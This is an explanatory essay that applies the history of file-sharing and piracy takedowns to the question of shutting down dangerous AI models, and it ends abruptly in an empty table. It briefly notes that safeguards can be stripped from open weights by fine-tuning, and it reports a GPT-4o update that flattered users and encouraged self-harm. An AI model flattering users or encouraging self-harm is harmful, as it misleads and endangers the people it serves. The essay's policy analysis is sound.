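# What peer-to-peer takedown history implies for shutting down dangerous AI models

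## What a takedown can reach, and what an AI model is made of

A takedown is any act meant to make a file, a service or a program unavailable. Courts order takedowns, police carry them out through seizures and arrests, sanctions agencies forbid people to deal with a service, and companies often delete what sits on their own machines. Since 1999, many takedowns have targeted services with no single off switch: file-sharing networks, drug markets hidden behind the anonymity network Tor, botnets (large groups of hijacked computers) and Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that obscure where money came from. AI models now raise a similar problem because the numbers that make up a trained model, its weights, fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. If a harmful model is already on many machines, what can still be shut down, and who can do it?

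### The parts of a distributed service

Besides the copies themselves, any such service needs a way for people to find a copy, fetch it over a network, run it on some machine and, often, pay for it. A pirate film site, for instance, has eight different targets for a takedown.

| Target | Everyday example | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The film file saved on a viewer's laptop | The viewer, or police who seize the laptop |
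| Index | The search page that lists where to download the film | The page's owner, or a search engine that drops it from results |
| Hosts | The company that rents out the web server | That company, on its own or under a court order |
| Operators and developers | The person who runs the site, or the programmer who wrote its software | Police, prosecutors, copyright owners who sue |
| Users | A student who downloads the film | Courts, police, the student's university |
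| Payments | The card processor that collects subscriptions | Banks, card networks, payment firms |
| Network path | The home internet provider, and the domain name that leads to the site | Internet providers, domain registrars and registries |
| Hardware | The physical server and its disks | The machine's owner, the data centre, police with a warrant |

Who should act first depends on the kind of abuse. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) assigns responsibility for domain names registered for a malicious purpose mainly to the registrars and registries that sell and administer them. If criminals have broken into an innocent website, the site's operator, and then the hosting provider, should clean it up, because cancelling the name would harm the victim.

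Police and companies have gone after most of these targets in one trade, the sale of DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks, from a few dollars a month, to customers with little technical skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the measures taken against them. PayPal closed booter accounts in 2017. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 booter domains, hosting firms and registrars helped redirect visitors to a police page, and American and British police arrested alleged operators. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests in 2024, after which booters almost vanished from search results. The agency also set up fake booters that showed a legal warning to anyone who registered.

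Some of these targets matter much more than others. A chokepoint is a part of a system that many users depend on and few parties control, so pressure on it affects all of those users. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for one in the business behind spam email. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced the registrars and servers behind the advertised shops, and placed more than 100 orders to learn which banks took the money. They called it a bottleneck, meaning a stage where sellers have few alternatives and, ideally, where switching is expensive.

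Concentration made a service a good target only if sellers couldn't easily replace it. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but sellers could buy a new domain from many other registrars, sometimes for less than a dollar. Web hosting was even easier to replace. Banks were harder, because a seller who lost one needed days or weeks to open an account elsewhere, and just three banks handled payment for over 95% of the advertised goods. The researchers kept placing orders for four months, during which sellers who changed banks moved almost entirely within the same small set and only one new bank appeared.

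Nobody cut off the banks in that study, so it measured dependence on them, not the effect of a takedown. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) treats the same pattern as a regularity of online crime. It says accounts, traffic and servers are cheap and easy to multiply, while ways of cashing out are scarce, require identity checks and grow slowly. But when PayPal closed booter operators' accounts, the operators lost revenue and then switched to cryptocurrency. Things that people give away, such as pirated films and many AI models, may have no payment stage to attack.

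Pressure on one service can also displace its users or sellers to another, though how much displacement to expect is disputed. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, calls it the exception rather than the rule and reports that when some crime does move, the amount is usually smaller than the reduction in crime. That evidence comes from offline policing. A burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn new streets, whereas a booter customer only has to open another website, and Vu and colleagues report that customers did move to other booters after earlier police actions. The offline findings are a good reason not to assume that displacement cancels every takedown, but they are weak evidence of how much displacement to expect online.

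### What an AI model consists of

A film file is complete in itself, and almost any computer can play it, but an AI model needs separate software and suitable chips to run. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, divide an AI system into components and ask who controls each. In training, a program running on specialised chips processes a large body of data and produces billions of weights. Using the finished model is called inference. The user's input first passes through any controls the operator has installed, such as a safety filter. Inference software then loads the weights onto the chips, combines the input with a system prompt (standing instructions the user normally does not see) and computes an output. The operator may keep a log of the exchange.

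For a takedown, what counts is what has to be present at the moment of use. That comes to four things:

- The weights file holds what the model has learned. Its developer controls it until somebody else obtains a copy.
- The inference software runs the model. Some companies keep theirs secret, while others publish it under licences that let anyone reuse it, and then it is as hard to withdraw as the weights.
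- The hardware does the computing. Nvidia and Google dominate the design of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and most users who need large amounts of computing rent it from cloud companies.
- The service around the model includes user accounts, filters, the system prompt, logs and billing. Whoever runs the service controls all of it.

Most of the safeguards people associate with a commercial chatbot are part of the service and are not included in the model file. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can easily switch off a filter shipped alongside a model. Safeguards trained into the weights last somewhat longer, but further training (fine-tuning) can undo them, and users have already disabled them this way in thousands of text models.

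Nobel and colleagues observe that hardware still constrains a model with public weights if the model can run only on a few privately owned clusters of chips. How much it does so depends on the memory and processing power the model needs.

### Hosted, leaked or published

The same model can be in one of three states, and they differ in who holds the weights.

When a model is hosted, one company keeps the weights and users reach the model through its servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), that company can monitor use, limit how fast anyone can send requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The company can use these powers quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively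 and encouraged self-harm. A government can also act through the host. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

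In the leaked state, a few outsiders have the weights, perhaps a thief, a foreign intelligence service or a careless business partner. The developer can still shut down its own service, but that doesn't affect the leaked copies. Investigators may be able to find every holder because there are so few, which makes this the only state in which tracking down the copies is a realistic plan. This state may not last. Unlike a spy who wants an exclusive advantage, someone who leaks on principle has no reason to keep the file private, and a single upload is enough to make the model public.

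In the published state, anyone can download the weights, and the host has no control over a copy once someone has downloaded it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in defence of open weights concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall all the existing copies, and that a determined person can still find a model that others have stored or put up elsewhere.

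The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads can slow a model's spread even though it cannot undo the release. People disagree about how much this helps. The reporter Tony Peng has argued that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy (2026) quotes this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* and disagrees. MacCarthy argues that people would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law reaches all of these. MacCarthy sees the real gap in facilities and companies outside US jurisdiction.

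Each of them is right about a different group of people. Someone who saved the file last month and owns a suitable machine needs neither Hugging Face nor Amazon, and MacCarthy's argument does not cover that person. But anyone who hears of the model only after the ban, or who has to rent the hardware, depends on the companies MacCarthy names. The states also overlap in practice, because cloud companies run published models as paid services for customers who never download anything. The provider can cut those customers off, just as it could with a hosted model.

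### Four measures of success

Whether a takedown has worked depends on which of four quantities one measures. Availability of copies is the number of places where a newcomer can get the file or reach the service. Volume of use is how much people use it, for any purpose. Harmful use is the part of that use that does damage, such as fraud or attacks. Duration is how long a drop in any of these three lasts.

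As an invented example, suppose a developer publishes a voice-cloning model and fraudsters use it to impersonate people's relatives on the phone. Fifty websites offer the file, and people make 100,000 recordings a day with it, 2,000 of them for fraud. A court orders the largest sites to delete the model. A month later, five sites still carry it and people make 40,000 recordings a day, so availability has fallen by 90% and volume of use by 60%. But the fraudsters saved the file before the order and still make 1,900 recordings a day, only 5% fewer. An official who counted websites at that point would consider the operation a great success, even though a bank would find almost as many defrauded customers as before. By the sixth month, volunteers have put the model back up on 45 sites under another name.

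If most of the fraudsters had instead rented the model from one website because they couldn't set it up themselves, closing that website might have halved the fraud, even with all fifty download pages still up.

The booter seizures show the same split in real data. Over half of the sites that police seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day. All the sites seized in a second wave, in May 2023, came back, after a median of two days. Measured by availability, the operation failed almost at once. But the revived sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than before, and the first wave cut the number of DDoS attacks worldwide by 20–40%. The second wave had little visible effect on attacks, and Vu and colleagues estimate that the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most. They also found signs that users had begun to think of booters as risky and that some operators had left the business,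 a slower change that none of these counts measure well.

Vu and colleagues could measure all this because a DDoS attack leaves traces on other people's networks, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home may leave none. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models generally cannot be monitored centrally and even their spread is hard to track. For AI, availability is therefore by far the easiest of the four to report, but a fall in it is the weakest evidence about harm.

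### Comparing one case with another

Three differences between cases matter enough that ignoring them would spoil a comparison.

Takedowns differ in how many parties have to cooperate. Action against three banks, or by the card-issuing banks of a single country, would have cut off most spam sales. Cutting them off through web hosts would have meant persuading companies across the world, with thousands more ready to take the business. Success at the banks is therefore no evidence that the same effort would work against hosts, and spam may still be stoppable even if a campaign against hosts fails.

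It also matters whether users have a legal substitute. A person who downloads songs without paying can get the same songs from a licensed shop or streaming service, and may be willing to if the price is fair. A booter customer who wants to knock a rival offline has no lawful alternative. Both kinds of user download the same AI models. Most can move to a safer model, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers speed this up by replacing a withdrawn model with a better one. The few who want what made the model dangerous have no legal substitute and the most reason to keep looking for a copy. A takedown should therefore reduce total use more than it reduces harmful use, unless the harmful users are the ones who most need a working service.

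The remaining difference is whether people need a running service or only a file. A booter earns nothing on a day when its servers are down. A saved film plays for as long as the disk lasts, and a network such as BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, can supply new viewers without a central server storing it. An AI model falls somewhere between. Saved copies of its weights survive a raid on the host, as copies of a film do, but each answer requires a fresh computation on a machine with enough memory and fast enough chips. Shutting down a model will be more like closing a booter if the model is so large that nearly everyone rents those machines, and more like suppressing a film if it runs on an ordinary laptop.

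## File-sharing networks in the courts, 1999 to 2009

### Napster and its central index

Napster, a free program for copying songs from other people's computers, opened in June 1999 and brought file sharing to a mass audience. By February 2001, 29% of adult internet users in the United States said they had downloaded music, up from 22% the previous summer, according to Pew Research Center's *The Music Downloading Deluge* (2001).

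Napster users copied songs directly from one another's computers, without the files passing through the company's servers. When someone logged on, the program sent the names of the song files on that person's disk to the servers, which combined the names from everyone online into one searchable index. A user searched for a title and picked a file from the list of matches. The server then supplied the internet address of the computer that had it, and the user's program downloaded the song from there. The copies were on millions of home computers, but nobody could find them without the company's index, so a court only had to deal with one company.

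The record companies sued, and in July 2000 a district court ordered Napster to stop helping people copy their music. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld most of that order in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). The record companies had to overcome a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that Sony was not liable for what people taped on its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The judges accepted that file sharing also had lawful uses and that they could not hold Napster liable merely for how its system worked. But Napster knew of specific infringing files and had not blocked the people who offered them, though it could have. It also had a duty to police its service, because it reserved the right to close any account and its future revenue depended on the users attracted by free music.

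The court limited Napster's duty to police its network to what the company could see, which was file names and not file contents. By this reasoning, a company with less control over its network would have less to police.

Under the revised order, the record companies had to supply the artist, the title and at least one file name for each song, and Napster had to block it. Users got around the filter by misspelling the names. Napster then built a filter that recognised the sound itself, and switched off file transfers to install it. In July 2001, the district judge ordered the company to keep them off until it could "get it down to zero". The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002) upheld the shutdown, and Napster filed for bankruptcy that June.

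Measured by use of Napster alone, the takedown was very successful, and most of the fall came before the shutdown. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* reported, citing the audience-research firm Jupiter Media Metrix, that home users in 14 countries spent 65% less time on Napster in June 2001 than in February. Jupiter's American figures show that people moved to other file-sharing programs. Between March and August 2001, Napster fell from 10.8 million home users to 5.5 million, while other programs rose from 1.2 million to 6.9 million, according to ClickZ's *Net Users Finding P2P Music Alternatives*. The combined total went from 12.0 million to 12.4 million, though these totals double-count anyone who used both Napster and another program.

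Downloads recovered as well. According to Adweek, another research firm, Webnoize, estimated that people downloaded more than 3 billion files from four other networks in August 2001, compared with 2.8 billion from Napster in its busiest month, February. Internet use was growing quickly, so some of August's downloaders had probably never used Napster. Even so, any drop in total copying was over within weeks of the shutdown.

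### Gnutella, FastTrack and the Grokster ruling

The programs that Napster's users moved to had no central index run by a company. One of them, Morpheus, used a network design called Gnutella. In its simplest form, a user's search request goes to a few other users' computers, each of which checks its own files and passes the request on to its neighbours. FastTrack, the design behind Kazaa and Grokster, made some of the more powerful home computers "supernodes", which kept temporary indexes of the files on the computers connected to them and forwarded requests to other supernodes. Seizing a supernode would have removed one small piece of the index, and its users could have connected to another. Courts could still act against the company that distributed the program and sold the advertising in it.

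Gnutella appeared in March 2000, before any court had ruled against Napster, so its design was not a response to the Napster judgment. *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (Giblin, 2012) describes later developers as routinely writing their software to stay outside the limits of existing liability.

Film and record companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, the distributor of Morpheus, but initially lost, in the district court in 2003 and on appeal in 2004. The courts found that Grokster and StreamCast did not learn of particular infringements when they could have acted on them, and had no means of supervising their users. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music case in which a court had shielded file-sharing companies from liability.

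On June 27, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that follow, whatever lawful uses the product has. This liability for inducing infringement requires proof of intent, and the court found ample evidence of it. StreamCast had planned advertisements that called its program the best alternative to Napster, and its chief technology officer had written that the goal was to get sued because that would put the company in the news. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both earned more from advertising as people downloaded more, although Souter wrote that this alone would not have proved unlawful intent.

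Grokster lost even though it had no central index, because the new rule depended on what a company had promoted rather than what it could control. Souter also gave a practical reason for going after distributors, which was that so many people were infringing that it might be impossible to enforce copyright against each of them. The rule was much less useful against a programmer who published similar software without advertising, a business plan or any encouragement to pirate. Its reach was still in dispute two decades later in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider.

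Grokster stopped distributing its program in November 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million, as Davis (2005) reported in *Grokster Shuts Down*. The network kept operating, and Bridis, of the Associated Press, wrote that people who already had the program were not expected to notice any change.

### How BitTorrent works

By then much of the traffic had moved to BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001. Cohen designed it for efficiency, since a popular file overloads the server that offers it. BitTorrent spreads the load by having people upload to one another while they are still downloading. The steps below follow *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008).

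1. The publisher's program cuts the file into equal pieces, most commonly of 256 kilobytes, and computes a hash for each. A hash is a short fingerprint, here 20 bytes long, and a piece that has changed in any way will in practice have a different one.
2. The publisher puts the hashes and the address of a tracker into a small torrent file and posts it on a website.
3. A downloader opens the torrent file. The downloader's program contacts the tracker, which replies with the internet addresses of other people sharing the same file. Together these people form a swarm.
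4. The program connects to some of them, finds out which pieces each one has, and requests the pieces it lacks, generally in random order. It checks every piece against its hash, so nobody can slip in a fake.
5. It offers each finished piece to the others, and gives priority to those who upload to it fastest.

Neither the website nor the tracker has to store any part of the film or song. BitTorrent has no built-in search, so people need an index site to find the torrent file. Authorities could therefore still seize two central parts, the index and the tracker.

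In May 2005, the month before the Grokster ruling, BitTorrent's developers announced a test version that could work without the tracker. It used a distributed hash table, or DHT, which spreads the list of who is sharing what across the users' own machines. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes how a search works. Every machine has a random 160-bit number, and every torrent has a number of the same length, computed from the contents of its torrent file. To find users sharing a torrent, a program queries the machines on its contact list whose numbers are closest to the torrent's. If those machines have the users' addresses, they return them. If not, they return the addresses of machines with closer numbers, and the program queries those. When the program can find no closer machines, it stores its own address on the closest ones so that the next person looking for the torrent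 can find it.

The program measures how close a machine is to a torrent by comparing their numbers, not their geography. It goes bit by bit, writes a 1 wherever the numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match, and reads the result as a distance. For example, with four bits instead of 160, a torrent numbered 1011 is at distance 0010, or 2, from machine 1001, and at distance 1000, or 8, from machine 0011, so the program asks machine 1001.

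Magnet links then made the torrent file on the website unnecessary. A magnet link can contain little more than the torrent's number, and the program gets the list of hashes from other users (Hazel and Norberg, 2008, *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files*).

Suppose a film is split into 1,000 pieces of 256 kilobytes. The hashes in its torrent file take up 20,000 bytes, while the number in its magnet link takes up 20 and can be written in an email as 40 characters. Ana has the whole film, Ben has 600 pieces and Carla has 700. When police seize the tracker, Ben and Carla can still finish their downloads because they already have Ana's address and each other's. Dev arrives the next day with the torrent file but can't find any of them, because the only address in it is the dead tracker's. If all four programs support the DHT, though, Dev can find the others without the tracker.

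Suppose Ana switches off her computer at the moment of the seizure. If Ben and Carla picked their pieces at random, Ben lacks 40% and Carla lacks 30%, so about 12% of the film, or 120 pieces, is missing from both computers. Neither can get past about 880 pieces until somebody with the rest joins. But ten people who each hold a random half of the film would together lack only about one piece in 1,000, because the chance that all ten lack a given piece is one in 1,024. The loss of one computer can therefore end a file's circulation in a small swarm, but not in a popular one.

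The DHT left some weak points. A newly installed program has no addresses for other machines and needs some first contacts, which Loewenstern and Norberg suggest placing in the torrent file. People still needed a website, or at least a message from someone, to learn that a torrent existed. The system also gave users no anonymity, because anyone, including an investigator, could get participants' addresses from the DHT. Brockmeier (2005) warned in *Trackerless torrents* that nothing about the system prevented detection, and that BitTorrent users upload while they download, which mattered because the industry had mostly pursued uploaders.

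### Suprnova, TorrentSpy and The Pirate Bay

BitTorrent had no search function, so the film industry went after the sites that indexed its files. The largest was Suprnova. *The BitTorrent P2P file-sharing system* (Pouwelse, 2004) called it the most popular place to find BitTorrent files and reported that BitTorrent made up 53% of all file-sharing traffic in June 2004. Suprnova's operator closed the site on December 19, 2004, the day after the article appeared and less than a week after Hollywood's trade association announced lawsuits against people who ran such services.

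The following August, traffic on eDonkey, an older network with its own search function, overtook BitTorrent's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2006). This is consistent with the closures pushing people towards a network that did not depend on websites, but the change in ranking could have other causes and does not show whether total copying fell. On BitTorrent itself, other index sites replaced those that had closed. TorrentSpy listed more than a million torrents by August 2007. The studios sued it in February 2006 and won in December 2007, and its operators closed it in March 2008.

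On May 31, 2006, Swedish police raided the company that hosted The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that ran both an index and a tracker, and took away the site's servers. The site was back within three days. Its operators had to restore only a database and the small torrent files, not the films themselves. At 20,000 bytes each, a million torrent files would take up 20 gigabytes, which fitted easily on a single disk. During the outage, people already connected to a swarm could continue, but newcomers could not join swarms that relied on The Pirate Bay's tracker unless those swarms had another tracker or a DHT.

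Prosecutors had more success against the people involved. On April 17, 2009, the Stockholm District Court convicted Fredrik Neij, Gottfrid Svartholm Warg, Peter Sunde and Carl Lundström of assisting copyright infringement, sentenced each to one year in prison and ordered them to pay 30 million kronor (roughly $3.5 million) in damages. In 2010 an appeals court cut three of the sentences to between four and ten months and raised the damages to 46 million kronor. The Pirate Bay stayed online throughout and later survived another raid and blocking orders in many countries. In November 2009 its operators chose to switch off its tracker, then the most heavily used in the world, because the DHT already did the same job.

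### Lawsuits against downloaders

American record companies began suing individual file sharers in 2003. By the summer of 2006 they had filed 18,000 cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kazaa Settles Piracy Suits*. In December 2008 they announced an end to the mass lawsuits.

The best evidence that the lawsuits deterred file sharing comes from their first months. FastTrack, the network behind Kazaa, fell from 5.5 million users in mid-2003 to 4 million in early 2004. Clarke reports in a survey of file-sharing networks that observers attributed the drop to publicity about the lawsuits, and adds that the drop may have been temporary. According to the same survey, FastTrack's market share was 60% before the drop and 40% after it. If those are shares of users, the whole market grew from about 9.2 million people to 10 million, so the lawsuits may have frightened people away from Kazaa without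 persuading them to stop sharing files.

Later counts show no lasting fall in file sharing. Stereophile's *Grokster Gone, RIAA Gloats* reports that the tracking firm BigChampagne counted 6.3 million users on file-sharing networks in October 2004 and 9.3 million a year later. By 2007 an average of close to 10 million were online at any one time, according to Giblin, who thinks individuals were largely unmoved because the chance of being caught was so remote. Even if the 9.3 million people counted in October 2005 had been the world's only file sharers, 18,000 lawsuits over three years would have reached fewer than one in 500 of them. These counts don't show how fast file sharing would have grown if nobody had been sued, so the lawsuits may still have had a modest deterrent effect.

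### What closed for good and what survived

Giblin notes that rights holders won every major case they brought against file-sharing software providers, and most of the remaining companies settled after Grokster. The common reading of this decade, that decentralisation beat the law, is therefore wrong about the companies.

| Service | How it ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | Court order, July 2001; bankruptcy, June 2002 | Volunteers ran compatible servers for a while; the name passed to a paid service |
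| Suprnova | Operator closed it, December 2004 | BitTorrent and rival indexes |
| Grokster | Settlement, November 2005, $50 million | Installed copies of the program |
| Kazaa | Settlement, July 2006, more than $115 million | A licensed service with filters |
| eDonkey | Settlement, September 2006, $30 million | Independent programs that used the same network |
| TorrentSpy | Lost in court and closed, March 2008 | BitTorrent and rival indexes |
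| The Pirate Bay | Operators convicted, April 2009 | The site itself |

MetaMachine, the company behind eDonkey, went further than Grokster. *eDonkey bites the dust* (Collier, 2006) reports that MetaMachine agreed to stop people from sharing files with copies of eDonkey they had already downloaded. But the settlement covered only MetaMachine's own software. It did not bind users of eMule, a separate open-source program for the same network that volunteers had been developing since 2002. When eDonkey settled, the law firm Pinsent Masons published an article that listed LimeWire and The Pirate Bay as the only major names left. LimeWire's code was also open source, but a company distributed it, and a federal court shut down the company's service in October 2010.

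The protocols fared better than the companies, though not all equally. After Napster closed, many people turned to OpenNap, a free imitation of its server software that anyone could run. Like Napster's, these servers relied on a central index. They faced the same legal pressure and soon lost most of their users. Gnutella and BitTorrent had no such index, and both outlived the companies and websites that had made them popular. Networks lasted partly because people could freely copy the software, and partly because they could run without a central operator to sue.

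Giblin makes the stronger claim that court victories against file-sharing companies led to more file-sharing programs. SourceForge, a site where programmers publish open-source projects, listed 2,180 projects in its file-sharing category in October 2007 and 3,502 fourteen months later. Giblin attributes this growth to a mistaken assumption in the law, which developed around physical goods, that making and distributing a product takes money and a business, both of which a lawsuit can threaten. Software needs neither, so removing the companies left development to people with little to lose. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. They begin more than two years after the Grokster ruling, they include projects that few people used, and Giblin acknowledges there are no reliable figures for earlier years.

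The industry did benefit from its victories. The Los Angeles Times described the Kazaa settlement as the end of a period in which the owners of file-sharing networks could make millions of dollars from pirated goods. Mitch Bainwol, head of the record companies' association, argued that each closure gave legal services more room to grow, but conceded, in remarks quoted in Hits Daily Double's *Grokster Post Mortem*, that file sharing could not be completely contained. By about 2007 rights holders had stopped bringing new cases against the main software providers. Giblin reports that they turned to internet providers instead, since every file sharer still needed a connection.

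## Blocking and seizing piracy sites, 2010 to 2026

### One blocked site, then 19, then 53

When an internet provider blocks a pirate site, the site keeps running but the provider's customers can't reach it in the usual way. Normally, when someone types a web address, the provider looks up the numerical address of the machine behind it. A blocking order tells the provider to stop doing this for certain sites. The High Court in London ordered British providers to block a pirate index called Newzbin2 in 2011, and by April 2015 its orders covered more than 125 sites. Customers could get around a block by using a different pirate site, finding a copy of the blocked one under a new name, or paying for a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country.

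In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) measured how consumers responded to three rounds of these orders. Internet providers with 98% of the British market blocked The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014, but the blocks did not remove any films from the internet.

The blocks covered almost everyone in Britain, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. A popular new Netflix series might attract both, but losing the pirate sites should affect someone who visited them fifty times a month much more than someone who never did. The comparison works if both groups would have changed their habits at the same rate without the blocks, which the researchers could partly check using the three months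 beforehand.

The data for the 2014 round cover 24,620 people who let a market research firm track their browsing. Those who had visited the 53 blocked sites less than once a month increased their visits to paid streaming services from 1.5 to 2.2 a month. The 122 heaviest users, who had visited the blocked sites 50 or more times a month, went from 1.0 to 3.2. If the heaviest users' visits would have risen by the same 0.7 as the light users' without the blocks, the blocks added about 1.5 visits a month for the heaviest users.

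The analysis of the full panel found that the blocks raised visits to paid services by 7–12% among people who had used the blocked sites. The increase was small in absolute terms, at one extra viewing session every four to six months. Among those without a subscription, the chance of taking one rose by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

The 2013 blocks produced a similar increase, of 8%, but the 2012 block of The Pirate Bay produced no lasting increase. The site's heaviest users cut their visits from 231 a month to 12, but their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, and they used VPNs slightly more.

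For legal viewing, these numbers support the common claim that blocking one site achieves nothing. The effect on piracy itself is less clear. Other torrent sites picked up only about a tenth of the visits that this group stopped making to The Pirate Bay, but visits are a poor measure of downloads because one visit can yield many files. In an earlier draft with the same title, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) described the result as a small reduction in total piracy and thought that many people had moved to copies of the site under other names.

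Blocking many sites works better, probably because it makes switching to another pirate site harder. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 19 may have to find a new one, learn to use it and risk downloading malware. At that point a Netflix subscription may be less trouble. Fear of enforcement is a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced visits to all the remaining pirate sites. In the 2013 data, visits fell at the remaining cyberlockers, which are sites that store files for users to share, but not at the remaining torrent sites. Several of the blocked sites had listed links to films on cyberlockers, so visits there more likely fell because people could no longer find those films easily.

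However, legal streaming also grew between the rounds, along with the number of sites blocked. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, only four months before the Pirate Bay block, and had far more customers by late 2013. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone might have pushed more people to legal services if it had happened two years later.

The 2013 result is also statistically fragile. The researchers had data on only ten groups of users for that round, and under their most cautious test, chance alone would produce a result that strong about 8% of the time. In 2014, heavy users also visited unblocked pirate sites less, but those visits were already falling before November. People selected for unusually heavy use in one period also tend to use less in the next, even without blocking. The researchers therefore made no claim about the size of this drop.

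According to the 2018 draft, the blocks changed the habits of moderate users more than those of heavy pirates or heavy users of legal services. This fits the expectation that taking down an AI model would reduce total use more than harmful use.

Dutch providers also blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, and Poort and colleagues found no lasting decrease in total Dutch piracy. A Dutch appeals court lifted the block for two providers in January 2014, partly because it had been ineffective. The block returned in 2017 after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the site. In *The Decline of Online Piracy* (2019), Quintais and Poort conclude that blocking individual sites has little or no effect on piracy, but they accept the British evidence that blocking many at once can work.

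### Removing the links and removing the files

Police sometimes shut down a site entirely, and the effect depends on whether the site hosted the films or only linked to them. Two closures seven months apart allow a rough comparison.

The German site kino.to listed at least 1.3 million links to films and television episodes. Less than 1% of these led to files on storage sites that its owners ran. Police took the site offline on June 8, 2011, and courts later sent six of its managers to prison for up to four and a half years.

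In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) compared the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany throughout 2011 with that of 15,000 people in France, Italy and Britain, where almost nobody used kino.to. Before the raid, the site received 79% of German visits to pirate streaming sites. Afterwards, its users cut their total visits to pirate sites by only about 27%, and the fall was steepest in the first five weeks. Among Germans as a whole the drop was 4.5%, and the researchers found no overall increase in legal viewing.

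New and existing sites took over quickly because most of the films were still on other companies' servers. In the second half of 2011, a new site called kinoX.to had about a third of the market, an older rival had another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. The next police operation would have had to close several sites to have the same reach. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert pointed out in an earlier working paper, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, that this fragmentation could make the market more resistant to future action.

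News coverage of the raid also seems to have led some new people to piracy. Germans who had never used kino.to but read an article about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from articles that named alternative sites or said that users would not get into legal trouble for streaming. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 100 people in the sample were in this group, and they may have been more curious about piracy to begin with. But nearly half of the articles that people in the sample read mentioned alternatives, and officials announcing a takedown have little control over what the articles include.

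Megaupload was a cyberlocker, so closing it removed the files themselves. Its servers held 25 petabytes of data (25 million gigabytes), and the site accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. American authorities charged its managers and shut it down on January 19, 2012, and police arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, in New Zealand. Every link to a film on Megaupload stopped working. Anyone who wanted to replace the collection had to upload the films again from copies kept elsewhere.

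Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared online film sales in 12 countries. In the month before the closure, nearly 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with just under 2% of American users. After the closure, sales rose by a further 2.5–3.3% for each additional percentage point of internet users who had visited Megaupload, as would be expected if the closure pushed people towards legal services. Danaher and Smith found no such pattern at the same time of year in 2013. They estimate that the closure increased three studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over 18 weeks.

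Because the estimate draws on only 12 countries, it depends heavily on a few of them, mainly France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico. Even the lower estimate implies that the closure raised online film sales by about 5% in the United States and about 50% in Spain. The Spanish figure is hard to believe, but it has little effect on the overall result because online film sales there were so small.

Part of the increase may have come from other sites' reactions. Fileserve, a competitor, stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded, and several other sites made similar changes. Seizing the servers without arresting anyone might not have prompted these changes, so the 6.5–8.5% estimate reflects the combined effect of the seizure and the arrests.

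The results for cinemas were different. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) used data on 308 films in 14 countries to compare films that had been available on Megaupload with films that had not. Films that opened on many screens gained from the closure relative to mid-sized releases, while films that opened on few screens lost. The researchers suggest that people who watched small films illegally had recommended them to friends, who then bought tickets. This explanation is reasonable, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on heavily. The estimated loss for small films was 85%, with a plausible range from 4% to 98%, and only about one observation in eighteen came from after the closure.

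The researchers' funding and the period they could observe both limit how far these results go.

| Study | Takedown | Time observed afterwards | Funding and data |
|---|---|---|---|
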